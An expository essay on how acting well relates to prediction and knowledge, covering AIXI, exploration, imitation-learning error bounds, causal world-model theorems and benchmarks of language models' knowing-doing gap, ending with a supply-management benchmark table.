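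The paper's main theorem is more favorable to predictors. It shows that next-word prediction tends to produce good coverage, and does so faster than it lowers the loss, provided that good answers are common enough in the training text. A model with good coverage needs only a checker and several attempts to perform well. This is a serious point against the learning claim, but it applies only where failed attempts do no harm. A mathematician can discard 99 bad proofs safely, but an engineer who deletes the customer database while trying to move it has already done damage.

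### From Solomonoff's predictor to Hutter's agent

In principle, not much separates an ideal predictor from an ideal actor. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff imagined feeding a general-purpose computer with random programs, each bit chosen by a coin flip. The probability that the computer's output begins with a given string x is

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over every program p whose output begins with x.

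Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits, so short programs count the most, much as simple environments do in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. To predict what comes after x, we compare the values of ξ for the possible continuations. Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a computer could calculate those probabilities. For an infinite sequence of bits, the expected squared differences between predicted and true probabilities add up to at most about 0.35 times the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, plus a constant. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 350, plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the differences must shrink towards zero.

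No computer can calculate ξ exactly, but neural networks can approximate it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on data generated by a universal computer and found that larger networks learned more general prediction strategies.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, turned the predictor into an agent called AIXI. At each step k, AIXI takes the action a_k that comes out of this calculation:

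a_k = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_k + … + r_m) · ξ(x_k … x_m | past, a_k … a_m)

Each "max" chooses the best action at one step, and each Σ adds up over everything the agent might perceive next, weighted by its probability. (The "argmax" at the front returns the best action itself.) The perceptions x include the rewards r, and m is the last step that counts. The commuter's sum is the same calculation with one step and two outcomes. If one replaced ξ with the true probabilities, the formula would give the best possible policy by definition. So a perfect predictor, a goal and an unlimited search together make an ideal actor. (Proofs also exist in the other direction, that an agent which acts well enough must contain a world model.)

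AIXI itself has to learn the probabilities as it goes. Hutter showed that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, 2026) still treats this kind of universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. But Hutter also showed that no active agent can have a guarantee as strong as the one for prediction.

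### Search and exploration

The rules of Go fit on a page, and anyone who has read them can predict the position that any legal move will produce. Choosing a good move is harder because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. There are about 130,000 ways to place the first two stones and about 17 billion ways to place the first four. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in 2017 by playing millions of games against itself, without studying any human games. It started with the rules, so it improved by working out their consequences rather than by learning new facts about how the game works.

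Hutter noted that unlimited computing power would make optimal chess trivial. With limited power, brute force is hopeless. A version of AIXI restricted to programs of at most l bits, each running for at most time t, takes about t × 2^l to compute. At 100 bits, the length of about 12 characters of plain text, that is more than 10^30 times t. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, but each fourfold fall would allow programs only two bits longer. Any practical actor therefore needs shortcuts, such as a learned sense of which moves are worth considering.

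This supports the learning claim if "knowledge" means knowing the rules. But the narrow definition of intelligence includes reasoning, and searching through moves is reasoning. A person who knows the rules of Go but plays badly lacks some of the intelligence in that definition, so the example is weaker evidence that intelligence differs from acting skill than it first seems.

The need to explore separates acting from predicting more clearly. A forecaster finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast, but an actor sees only the results of the action it took. Someone who always commutes by bus doesn't find out whether the train is faster. Similarly, AIXI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes, but not necessarily for the ones it avoids.

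Sometimes intelligence cannot help an agent choose well. An agent might face two doors that lock behind whoever goes through, with lasting reward behind one and nothing behind the other. If it cannot tell them apart, it will choose wrongly half the time, and it can never use what it learns because it cannot go back. A predictor watching the same scene would make at most one mistake and be right from then on.

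Even when every mistake is reversible, an agent may never try the better option. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a "dogmatic" prior, a set of starting assumptions that keeps AIXI on any given policy as long as the rewards AIXI expects from that policy are not too close to zero. Roughly, the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from the policy would be disastrous, so it never tries one and never learns otherwise. A bad prior leads Solomonoff's predictor to make only a limited number of errors, but it can keep an agent on a poor policy forever.

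The usual remedy is to make the agent experiment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) points out that the original proof of optimality for Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI that predicts the value of its own actions, made unjustified assumptions. If the agent instead acts at random in a small fraction of steps, its performance provably comes close to the best possible in the long run. A pure predictor never has to take such random actions, which could do serious harm on a live server.

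### Observing an action and choosing it

Learning from records of experts could help a model avoid dangerous experiments, but if the records leave out what the experts knew, the model can predict the records perfectly and still act on false conclusions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't mention how the expert knew. In half of them the expert finds the prize in box 1, and in the other half, in box 2. Once the model observes that the expert has opened box 1, it correctly gives the prize a probability of 1.

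Now let the model choose. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random, and suppose it picks box 1. If it treats this choice in the same way as an expert's choice, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 opened) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model is now certain of a prize, although the true chance is ½. An expert's choice is evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it, but the model chose by coin flip, so its choice is not evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a self-delusion. The correct calculation leaves out the factors for the choice (the 1 and the 0 in the formula), so the probability stays at ½. In the notation of causal inference, P(prize | box 1) is 1 but P(prize | do(box 1)) is ½, where "do" marks an action imposed from outside.

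Over many steps the mistake can reinforce itself. In another of their examples, a slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which is best and pulls it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3, wins nothing, and counts its own pull as evidence. The pull raises the odds that arm 3 is better than any given rival by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6, while the loss lowers them only by a factor of 3, so the odds double overall. In one run of 20 rounds, such an imitator pulled a bad arm 19 times and won 5 times. When the imitator instead treated its pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the last five rounds in all three published runs.

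Language models can make the same mistake. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model may then treat its own guess as evidence and repeat the error with more confidence. The problem disappears when the model can observe whatever the expert relied on. If the model sees less than that, Ortega and colleagues show that more recordings of the same kind won't remove the problem. One remedy is to have an expert watch the model act and say what they would have done in each situation it reaches.

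Douglas and colleagues found a related failure that occurs even when nothing is hidden. In their card game, players choose a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever comes later, and every other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and its users then ask it to play as a winner would. A random player wins with three diamonds one time in eight and after an opening heart one time in four, so two-thirds of winners opened with a heart. The model therefore opens with a heart two times in three, even though it would always win after opening with a diamond, because it would then play two more. In effect, it chooses its first move as if its later moves would be random, like those of the players it learned from.

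Here too the remedy is practice. A short calculation shows that if developers let the model play, retrain it on its own games and again ask for winning moves, the odds of opening with a diamond rather than a heart double each time, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues proved in general that repeating this retraining leads to the best policy in the limit and also removes self-delusions. These two failures are good evidence for the learning claim, because the models predicted their training data as well as anything could and still chose badly. They also suggest that what the models lack may be fairly easy to add where practice is safe.

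### How small errors add up

Small errors can also make an imitator fail, even when the records leave nothing out. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of good drivers rarely show how to get back from the verge. An imitator that drifts once is then in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell bounded how much worse an imitator can do than the expert it copies. Suppose the imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, and a bad step adds at most 1 to its total loss. Over T steps, its loss can exceed the expert's by as much as εT². If it instead trains on the situations it reaches itself, and can recover from its mistakes, the excess is only about εT. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the excess can reach 100 in the first case, which means losing every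 step, but is about 1 in the second.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the intuition for why the bound grows with the square of the task's length. A longer task offers more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps for that mistake to ruin. An imitator that gets every step wrong from its first mistake onward loses about 37 steps out of 100 on average, but only about half a step out of 10. The bound of 100 therefore overstates even this imitator's loss, but making the task ten times as long still multiplies the loss by about 70.

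*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger, a method for getting the smaller figure. The imitator first learns from the expert's recordings and then acts for itself. The expert labels each situation the imitator got into with the right action, and the imitator retrains on all the data so far. After several rounds, the data include the edge of the road as well as the middle of the lane. DAgger did better than earlier approaches on a racing game and *Super Mario Bros.* Its exact bound is uεT, where u is the most additional error one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On an open road u is small, but beside a cliff it can be as large as T, which makes the bound εT² again.

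For more than a decade, these results seemed to show that learning from recordings alone was fundamentally worse. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic growth disappears if the expert is deterministic and follows the same rule at every step, and the imitator trains with the logarithmic loss and is capable of representing that rule. The imitator's shortfall then grows in proportion to T, or does not grow at all if the total reward available stays fixed as tasks get longer. The proof is based on whole demonstrations instead of single steps. With enough demonstrations, the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in a run may fall to about 0.01. A departure can affect at most 100 steps, so the expected shortfall is about 1. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, imitators did about as well on long runs as on short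 ones.

These conditions matter for language models because the people who wrote the text on the internet did not follow one deterministic rule. When an expert's choices are random, error can again grow with the square of the number of steps unless mistakes are recoverable. The problem can be worse for robots. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that when actions vary continuously, as steering angles do, a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where the effects of a disturbance would fade if nobody did anything. The recordings don't show which of two systems the imitator is in, and corrections that would steady one can destabilize the other. Committing to several actions at a time can help, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough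 range of situations. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid the exponential growth in general.

### Learning to act by watching

Passive training can still teach a good deal about how to act. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to experiment by reading about other people's experiments. They built small worlds of five variables, A to E, with different causal links between them each time. An expert changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. They trained a neural network only to imitate recordings of this expert.

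In the training recordings, D never had any influence on E. The network then acted in worlds where changing D was the best way to raise E. It experimented, discovered the new link, and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices were much closer to the optimal ones than to those of simpler strategies, such as repeating whatever had worked best so far. In a version with ten variables, it also learned to test only the variables that a cue marked as relevant, even in combinations it had never seen marked together.

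The researchers gave a similar puzzle to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. The model had to find out which feature of some objects (colour, shape or texture) determined the reward. With four worked examples in its prompt, it could solve cases where the reward depended on a feature that had never determined it in the examples, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

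This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues, because the expert in Lampinen's worlds started out ignorant and learned everything from experiments that appear in the recordings, so the imitator had the same information. Text about science or fixing software often records attempts, results and explanations in the same way, and passive learning from it may teach a general method for finding things out. The system must still be able to act to get the answer in a new case. Lampinen and colleagues warn that their worlds were small and simple, and they expect active training to give more robust results.

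*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared active and passive learners on 31 tasks in simulated robotics and simple games. An active agent gathered its own experience, while passive agents learned from the same data without acting, like the carried kitten in Held and Hein's experiment. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had introduced this design for agents that learn without a world model. The 2025 agents had a world model and practised inside it, but the passive ones still tended to do worse. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal, and the passive ones wandered into areas where the data were sparse and their predictions poor.

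One test comes close to isolating the claim that learning to act differs from learning to know. The researchers gave passive agents a world model equivalent to the active agent's throughout training, but the passive agents still performed worse than the active agent, though by varying amounts. A passive agent caught up once it could gather its own experience where its predictions were worst, and it needed interactions amounting to only 6 per cent of the original dataset. Recordings of an expert were not enough by themselves, but adding recordings of exploration helped, even though another agent had done the exploring.

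## Whether acting well requires knowledge or produces it

Some passively trained agents acted poorly even after researchers gave them an active agent's world model. The opposite combination would be a system that acts well in many situations but knows little about any of them. If no such system is possible, the conceptual claim holds in only one direction: a system can know a lot without acting well, but not the reverse. And if acting is the best way to gain knowledge, keeping an AI system passive will limit what it can learn.

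The roboticist Rodney Brooks defended something close to this combination in 1991. He argued that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps looking and reacting can behave intelligently without an internal representation of its surroundings. An earlier theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby doesn't rule this out, despite the title of their 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024) of Google DeepMind point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. A regulator that does the same thing in every state could meet that condition.

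### What an adaptable agent must know

Richens and Everitt proved the stronger result that if an agent makes nearly the best decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model represents what influences what, and how strongly. Decisions are nearly the best when they have low regret, which is the value lost by not acting in the best available way. If regret is zero, the model is exact, and while regret is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to it.

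In the proof, we infer what the agent knows from the points at which its choices change. The commuter in the earlier example should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20 per cent. Suppose we tell the commuter that, with probability q, someone will make it rain whatever the weather would have been. If the natural chance of rain is p, the new chance is q + (1 − q)p. If we raise q slowly from zero and a commuter who never makes mistakes starts carrying the umbrella at q = 0.1, then 0.1 + 0.9p = 0.2. The commuter's forecast, p, is therefore about 0.11. Interfering with other variables, such as air pressure, would reveal how they affect the rain. A commuter who tolerates some regret may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

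The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed but cannot practise under the new conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a certain treatment. To keep judging risks well without experimenting on the patients, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. The theorem applies only to agents that can cope with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and it excludes a few finely balanced environments.

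The theorem's most important assumption here is that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, just as carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. The theorem therefore covers diagnosis and classification, but not moving a website. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend further because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs, but the current version excludes the cases in which acting differs most from predicting.

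### Recovering a world model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with those cases. They describe an environment as a set of states, such as a server that is running or down, and actions that move it from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of all these probabilities. (Usage varies. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.)

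They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The last condition rules out irreversible changes, such as a door that locks permanently behind the agent. The agent has at least two actions and does not choose at random. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent.

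The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the bound is about 0.075. Making it ten times smaller takes goals about a hundred times as deep. Depth can also make up for unreliability. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but on goals of depth 1,001, has a bound of about 0.071. The bound is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.001, the first agent's bound is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability, so the agent need not know whether a one-in-a-thousand accident can happen at all.

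The recovery procedure gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know the chance that restarting a crashed server brings it back. The agent's goal is either to press button A and then get at most r successes in 20 restarts, or to press button B and then get more than r. It must choose a button before the first restart. We start with r = 0 and raise it by one each time. If the true chance is 0.7, the probability of at most 13 successes is 39 per cent, and of at most 14, 58 per cent. An optimal agent therefore switches from B to A at r = 14, which gives an estimate of 14/20, or 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch somewhat earlier or later. The procedure uses only the agent's responses, so it doesn't require access to the agent's internal workings.

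Agents that optimise only the next step are an exception. To choose the action most likely to succeed immediately, an agent has to know which action that is, but not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can extract any useful bound on the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the choices are optimal. (A language model also works one word at a time, but its output is a list of probabilities, so anyone can read its predictions directly.)

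An experiment tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formal bound guaranteed nothing. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell as the agents mastered deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

### How much knowledge the theorems guarantee

The either-or goals are bets on how often something happens, so an agent that does well on them can forecast almost by definition. An agent with narrower goals can do well while knowing much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward contains n log m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m the number of actions. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full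 world model consists of 2,000 probabilities. The variety of the goals is therefore the reason an agent has to know so much. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes the same point in general terms, that no theorem can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

Nayebi also relaxes the assumptions, requiring only that regret be low on average over the test goals and allowing the agent to choose partly at random. If the agent sees only part of its surroundings, it must also have a memory that distinguishes between histories with different likely futures. But even perfect performance on the tests would not in general show that the agent has counterfactual knowledge. An agent may know how often restarting works and how often waiting works, yet not know whether waiting would have worked on a particular occasion when restarting failed.

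Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, similarly extends the original theorem for δ below one half. Oddly, the goals refer to the true state of the world even when the agent cannot see it, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. In the proof, the best policy makes one informed choice between the two bets and then moves at random. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, recover a more modest model that predicts what the agent will observe. They assume that the environment can return to an earlier situation for repeated tests.

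A more serious criticism is that one cannot assume an agent keeps a fixed δ as n grows, the premise that would make the recovered model arbitrarily accurate. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that, for any δ below 1, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state will violate the required success rate on some goal if the goals may be deep enough. They propose checking an agent's knowledge one transition at a time instead. In a maze with 625 cells, their agent fetched a key and opened a door without trouble when these lay at transitions that had passed the check, but often got stuck in loops when they lay at transitions that had failed it.

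For goals of depth 100, Lu and colleagues reduce the guaranteed error from about 5.3 percentage points to 0.67. But their check requires an outside estimate of the true probability, so it works better at a test site than in an unfamiliar environment. Because their agents planned with an explicit model built from random exploration, the experiments show that the method can find knowledge an agent already has. They don't show that an agent built without a model would have to acquire one.

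Together, these results support the claim that acting well requires knowledge, but only knowledge relevant to the agent's tasks. An agent that can move many different websites must have information about how disks fill up and how web addresses change, but it does not need to know anything about tides. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that agents able to achieve goals common to many tasks must encode a partial model of the world. Richens and colleagues add that the policy must contain the information, but that their theorem does not show whether the agent uses it to plan.

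Something can have large effects without knowledge, but it needs knowledge to succeed by adapting to circumstances. A commenter on the online post *clarifying the agent like structure problem* discusses nuclear bombs and pathogens, which reliably bring about certain end states without a world model. The commenter argues that a bomb does the same thing wherever it is, and that a pathogen that does not evolve cannot steer the world robustly.

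### Acting in order to learn

If acting well requires knowledge, an agent may be able to get some of it from its own actions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that, apart from their commercial advantages, agents will do better than tool AIs at both inference and action. A tool AI computes and displays answers for people to act on. An agent can also choose which data to learn from, how long to compute before answering, and which experiment to run next. Since some data are far more informative than others, a system that chooses well should learn more from the same amount of data.

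Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool. An agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, as a tool does, and it can do better when further actions help. The essay adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile.

Even under these conditions, the proof shows only that the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool, since the agent's options include all of the tool's. Training may not find the best agent, because data and computing power are limited and a larger set of options takes longer to search. If a tool and an agent may each take 100 measurements, for example, the agent might use 20 of them to learn that its choice of measurements makes no difference. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of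 the number of useful measurements, so the agent's error would be about 12 per cent larger than the tool's. An agent rewarded for sales may also give less accurate answers than a tool trained for accuracy, even if it could have given the same ones.

Medical trials are a better argument for choosing one's data. Suppose researchers have ten treatments and 1,000 patients. The best treatment cures 60 per cent of patients, the runner-up 50 per cent, and each of the others 10 per cent. If the researchers give each treatment to 100 patients, the runner-up will look better than the best about 8 per cent of the time. If they instead try each treatment on 20 patients, drop the eight that do worst, and divide the remaining 800 patients between the other two, the chance of picking the wrong treatment falls to less than half a per cent. Statisticians call the problem of finding the best option in this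 way best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines.

The gain comes entirely from letting early results decide what to do next. This makes the estimated cure rate for each of the eight poor treatments less precise, with a typical error of about 7 percentage points instead of 3. Gwern accepts that a fixed design can be ideal for someone who wants equally precise estimates of everything. The gain shrinks if all ten treatments are nearly equal, because 20 patients each are then too few to show which to drop.

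But this kind of choice requires very little agency. The rule for dropping treatments is simple enough to state in a sentence, and doctors can carry it out. Gwern counts even attention mechanisms, the parts of a neural network that set how much weight each piece of the input gets, as actions. By that standard, a language model that has only learned to predict text is already an agent. The argument is a good reason to let systems choose what to examine and how long to think, but a much weaker reason to give them lasting goals or direct control of a laboratory, since people can run the experiments a system suggests, though more slowly.

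### Kittens, chess and fluids

Chai and Railton trace the connection between acting and learning back to evolution. Even the earliest agents faced problems in getting what they needed to survive, and those that adjusted when results differed from expectations could solve more of them. On their account, intelligence, meaning flexible problem-solving, could emerge only because the agency that sustains it evolved alongside it. They write, "Inquiry is a form of agency, and agency is a form of inquiry." An action based on an expectation also tests that expectation.

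This is a plausible history of animals, but engineered systems need not develop the same way. A language model starts with the written results of experiments that people have already done. Chai and Railton list AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, among the systems that people do not usually consider agents. It learned from structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories. Somebody had to act to produce that knowledge, but the system that acquired it did not have to.

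In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether a young animal can benefit from another's movements. They raised kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs inside a cylinder with striped walls for a few hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness, and a bar connected it to a gondola that carried the other. Both saw much the same scene, but only the walking kitten controlled how it changed. Afterwards the active kittens put out their paws when the experimenters lowered them towards a surface, and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. The carried kittens did neither reliably, though they recovered within days once they could run about in the light.

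Later critics suggested that the carried kittens had stopped paying attention because nothing they did affected what they saw. In the 1980s Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that could not walk around also learned to avoid the deep side if they had interesting moving objects to watch, which suggests that attention may matter more than movement. The tests also measured whether the kittens used sight to guide their bodies, so a carried kitten may have seen the drop without learning what to do about it. On that reading, the experiment supports the learning claim better than it supports the idea that knowledge depends on action.

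AlphaZero is a clearer case of a system that produced its own knowledge. DeepMind's 2017 program extended AlphaGo Zero's self-play method from Go to chess and shogi. According to Chai and Railton, its developers argued that it played better as they removed human input, and the former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote that it had become the expert on chess. It found new moves by acting on its current judgement and correcting that judgement when it lost. But the rules of each game provided a perfect simulator in which losing did no harm, and few practical tasks have such a simulator.

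Mathematics is similar, since a failed proof does no harm. In September 2026 an internal OpenAI system proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce a singularity in finite time, meaning that speeds become infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a computer-checkable version of the proof and says that the question had been open for roughly 90 years. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they worked for a combined total of about a century.

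Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) described the result as massive but controversial. The agents found the proof without measuring any real fluid. The equations already determined the answer, as the rules of Go determine the best move, so in the narrow sense of intelligence the work was reasoning. It was also organised action, because searching for a long proof requires deciding which approaches to pursue and when to abandon them. Measuring how much the organisation contributed would require giving a single agent the same computing power.

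### An unequal dependence

In principle, knowledge can also be enough for action. Richens and Everitt proved that an approximate causal model is enough to identify good decisions, with regret that grows in proportion to the model's errors. But finding those decisions can require more search than any computer could carry out, and an agent also has to recognise when its model is worth consulting. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents built on vision-language models, giving them a separate world model for looking ahead. The agents generally did worse when forced to use it than when they could choose whether to. Errors in the world model could explain part of this, but an agent that was good at using forecasts would have discounted the bad ones.

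A system can therefore know a great deal and have little skill at acting on it, but it cannot be skilled at a wide range of long tasks without knowing a good deal about what they involve. A thermostat can work from one temperature reading only because it has one task. Success at long and varied tasks is thus evidence of both acting skill and knowledge, whereas a high exam score may be evidence of knowledge alone.

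## What language models know and fail to act on

In John Duncan's experiments on goal neglect, people could repeat an instruction correctly and still fail to follow it. Researchers have reported a similar failure in language models, called the knowing-doing gap, in which a model holds or states a correct belief but does not act on it. A high exam score followed by a failed task is poor evidence of this gap, because the exam may have tested different knowledge from what the task required. Better experiments measure belief and action in the same episode.

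### Correct calculations, greedy choices

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the slot-machine problem in which the player has 50 presses and several buttons with unknown average payouts. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the player learns more about that button. In the paper's version, the bonus is √(1/n) after n presses of that button, so a button that has paid 0.5 on average scores 1.5 after one press and 1.0 after four. An untried button has an infinite score, so a player following the rule tries every button once before repeating any.

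The researchers told Gemma2 27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this rule, calculate the scores and then press the button the calculation favoured. They ran 64 games and counted the model's written reasoning as correct if it gave the highest score to the right button. It did so 87 per cent of the time. But when the reasoning was correct, the model pressed the right button only 21 per cent of the time. In 58 per cent of cases it pressed the "greedy" button, the one with the highest score among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent for the greedy choices.)

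The greedy button and the right button can differ only while some button remains untried, so the experiment showed specifically that the model was reluctant to try something new, even just after working out that it should. It was also reluctant when nobody mentioned the UCB rule. With ten buttons, the 27B model tried an average of 6.5 in 50 presses, and a 2B model tried four. The 2B model also had a cruder fault. When the record of past presses repeated one button many times, it chose that button 96 per cent of the time, however low the reward, compared with 14 per cent for the 27B model.

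Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models by reinforcement learning, using reasoning the models had written themselves and rewards from the games. Afterwards, both models lost less reward to bad choices, and the share of buttons the 2B model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus for pressing an untried button raised that share from about 50 to 70 per cent. The method also worked in noughts and crosses, where each move changes the situation the player faces next. With a win worth 1 and a loss −1, the 2B model's average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to drawing.

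Schmied and colleagues conclude that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect because they measured the gap in the 27B model and trained the two smaller ones. The smaller models may also have played better because they calculated better, rather than because they followed their calculations more faithfully. Imitation worked well too. A 2B model trained on recordings of UCB play did about as well as UCB itself, so the missing skill was easy to add, at least for games of the kind the model had practised.

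### A supply task with a fair reference

Gemma2 is small by current standards, and pressing buttons is very different from running a business. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) tested four newer models as the stock manager of an electronics importer over 26 weeks. The manager's costs depend on six conditions it cannot observe directly: demand, a supplier's health, freight prices, port congestion, product quality, and whether the Suez Canal is open. Each week the model reads a dashboard of noisy signs, such as how long ships are waiting for a berth, then places an order and has to write down what it thinks is happening.

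Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week, but is limited to 20 units a week. Each unit of unmet demand costs the importer $20, and each unit in stock or on its way costs $1 a week. A manager that notices a problem early can deal with it cheaply if it orders accordingly.

Total cost doesn't show why a model did badly. Suppose a model spends $8,500, while a reference program that can see all six hidden conditions spends $5,000. If nobody with only the dashboard could have spent less than $7,000, then $2,000 of the $3,500 shortfall comes from information the model never had, and the model shouldn't be blamed for failing to act on it. In this task, the count of ships passing through the canal drops in exactly the same way in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure, so even an ideal observer can't tell them apart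 at first. According to Deb and Krishnan, the reference programs in earlier benchmarks of this kind had access to hidden data or hindsight.

The researchers' reference program uses only the information on the dashboard. It keeps a probability for every state of each hidden condition and updates these probabilities every week by Bayes' rule. It then simulates about 200 possible futures and picks from a short list the action with the lowest average cost. The researchers could build such a program because the hidden conditions change independently of one another and of anything the manager does. The same random seed therefore produces the same 26 weeks of hidden conditions for every player.

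At the other end of the scale is a simple rule that ignores the signs. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including units in transit, up to a fixed level. Average demand is 20 units a week with a standard deviation of 4, the rule has to cover four weeks, and its safety factor is 1.67. The level is therefore 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4, or about 93 units. A model's skill is the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

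skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the model) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the reference)

On one seed, the simple rule spent $9,101, the reference program $6,932 on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Sonnet 5 therefore saved $562 compared with the simple rule, while the reference program saved $2,169, which gives Sonnet 5 a skill score of 562/2,169, or 0.26. A score below 0 means the model would have done better to ignore the dashboard and follow the simple rule.

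Each model played the same 50 seeds once. A separate language model read the weekly notes, without seeing the hidden conditions, and listed what each note described as a current problem.

| Model | Hidden problems detected | Average skill | Seeds on which it beat the simple rule | Stock ran out in weeks with a diagnosed problem | Stock ran out in weeks with an undiagnosed problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
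| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% | 12% |

The models were almost equally good at noticing trouble, usually in the week it began, and very unequal at dealing with it. DeepSeek and Grok had negative scores on average even though they named problems slightly faster than the other two. (A few very expensive runs account for DeepSeek's average. Its median score was 0.15, and it beat the simple rule more often than not.)

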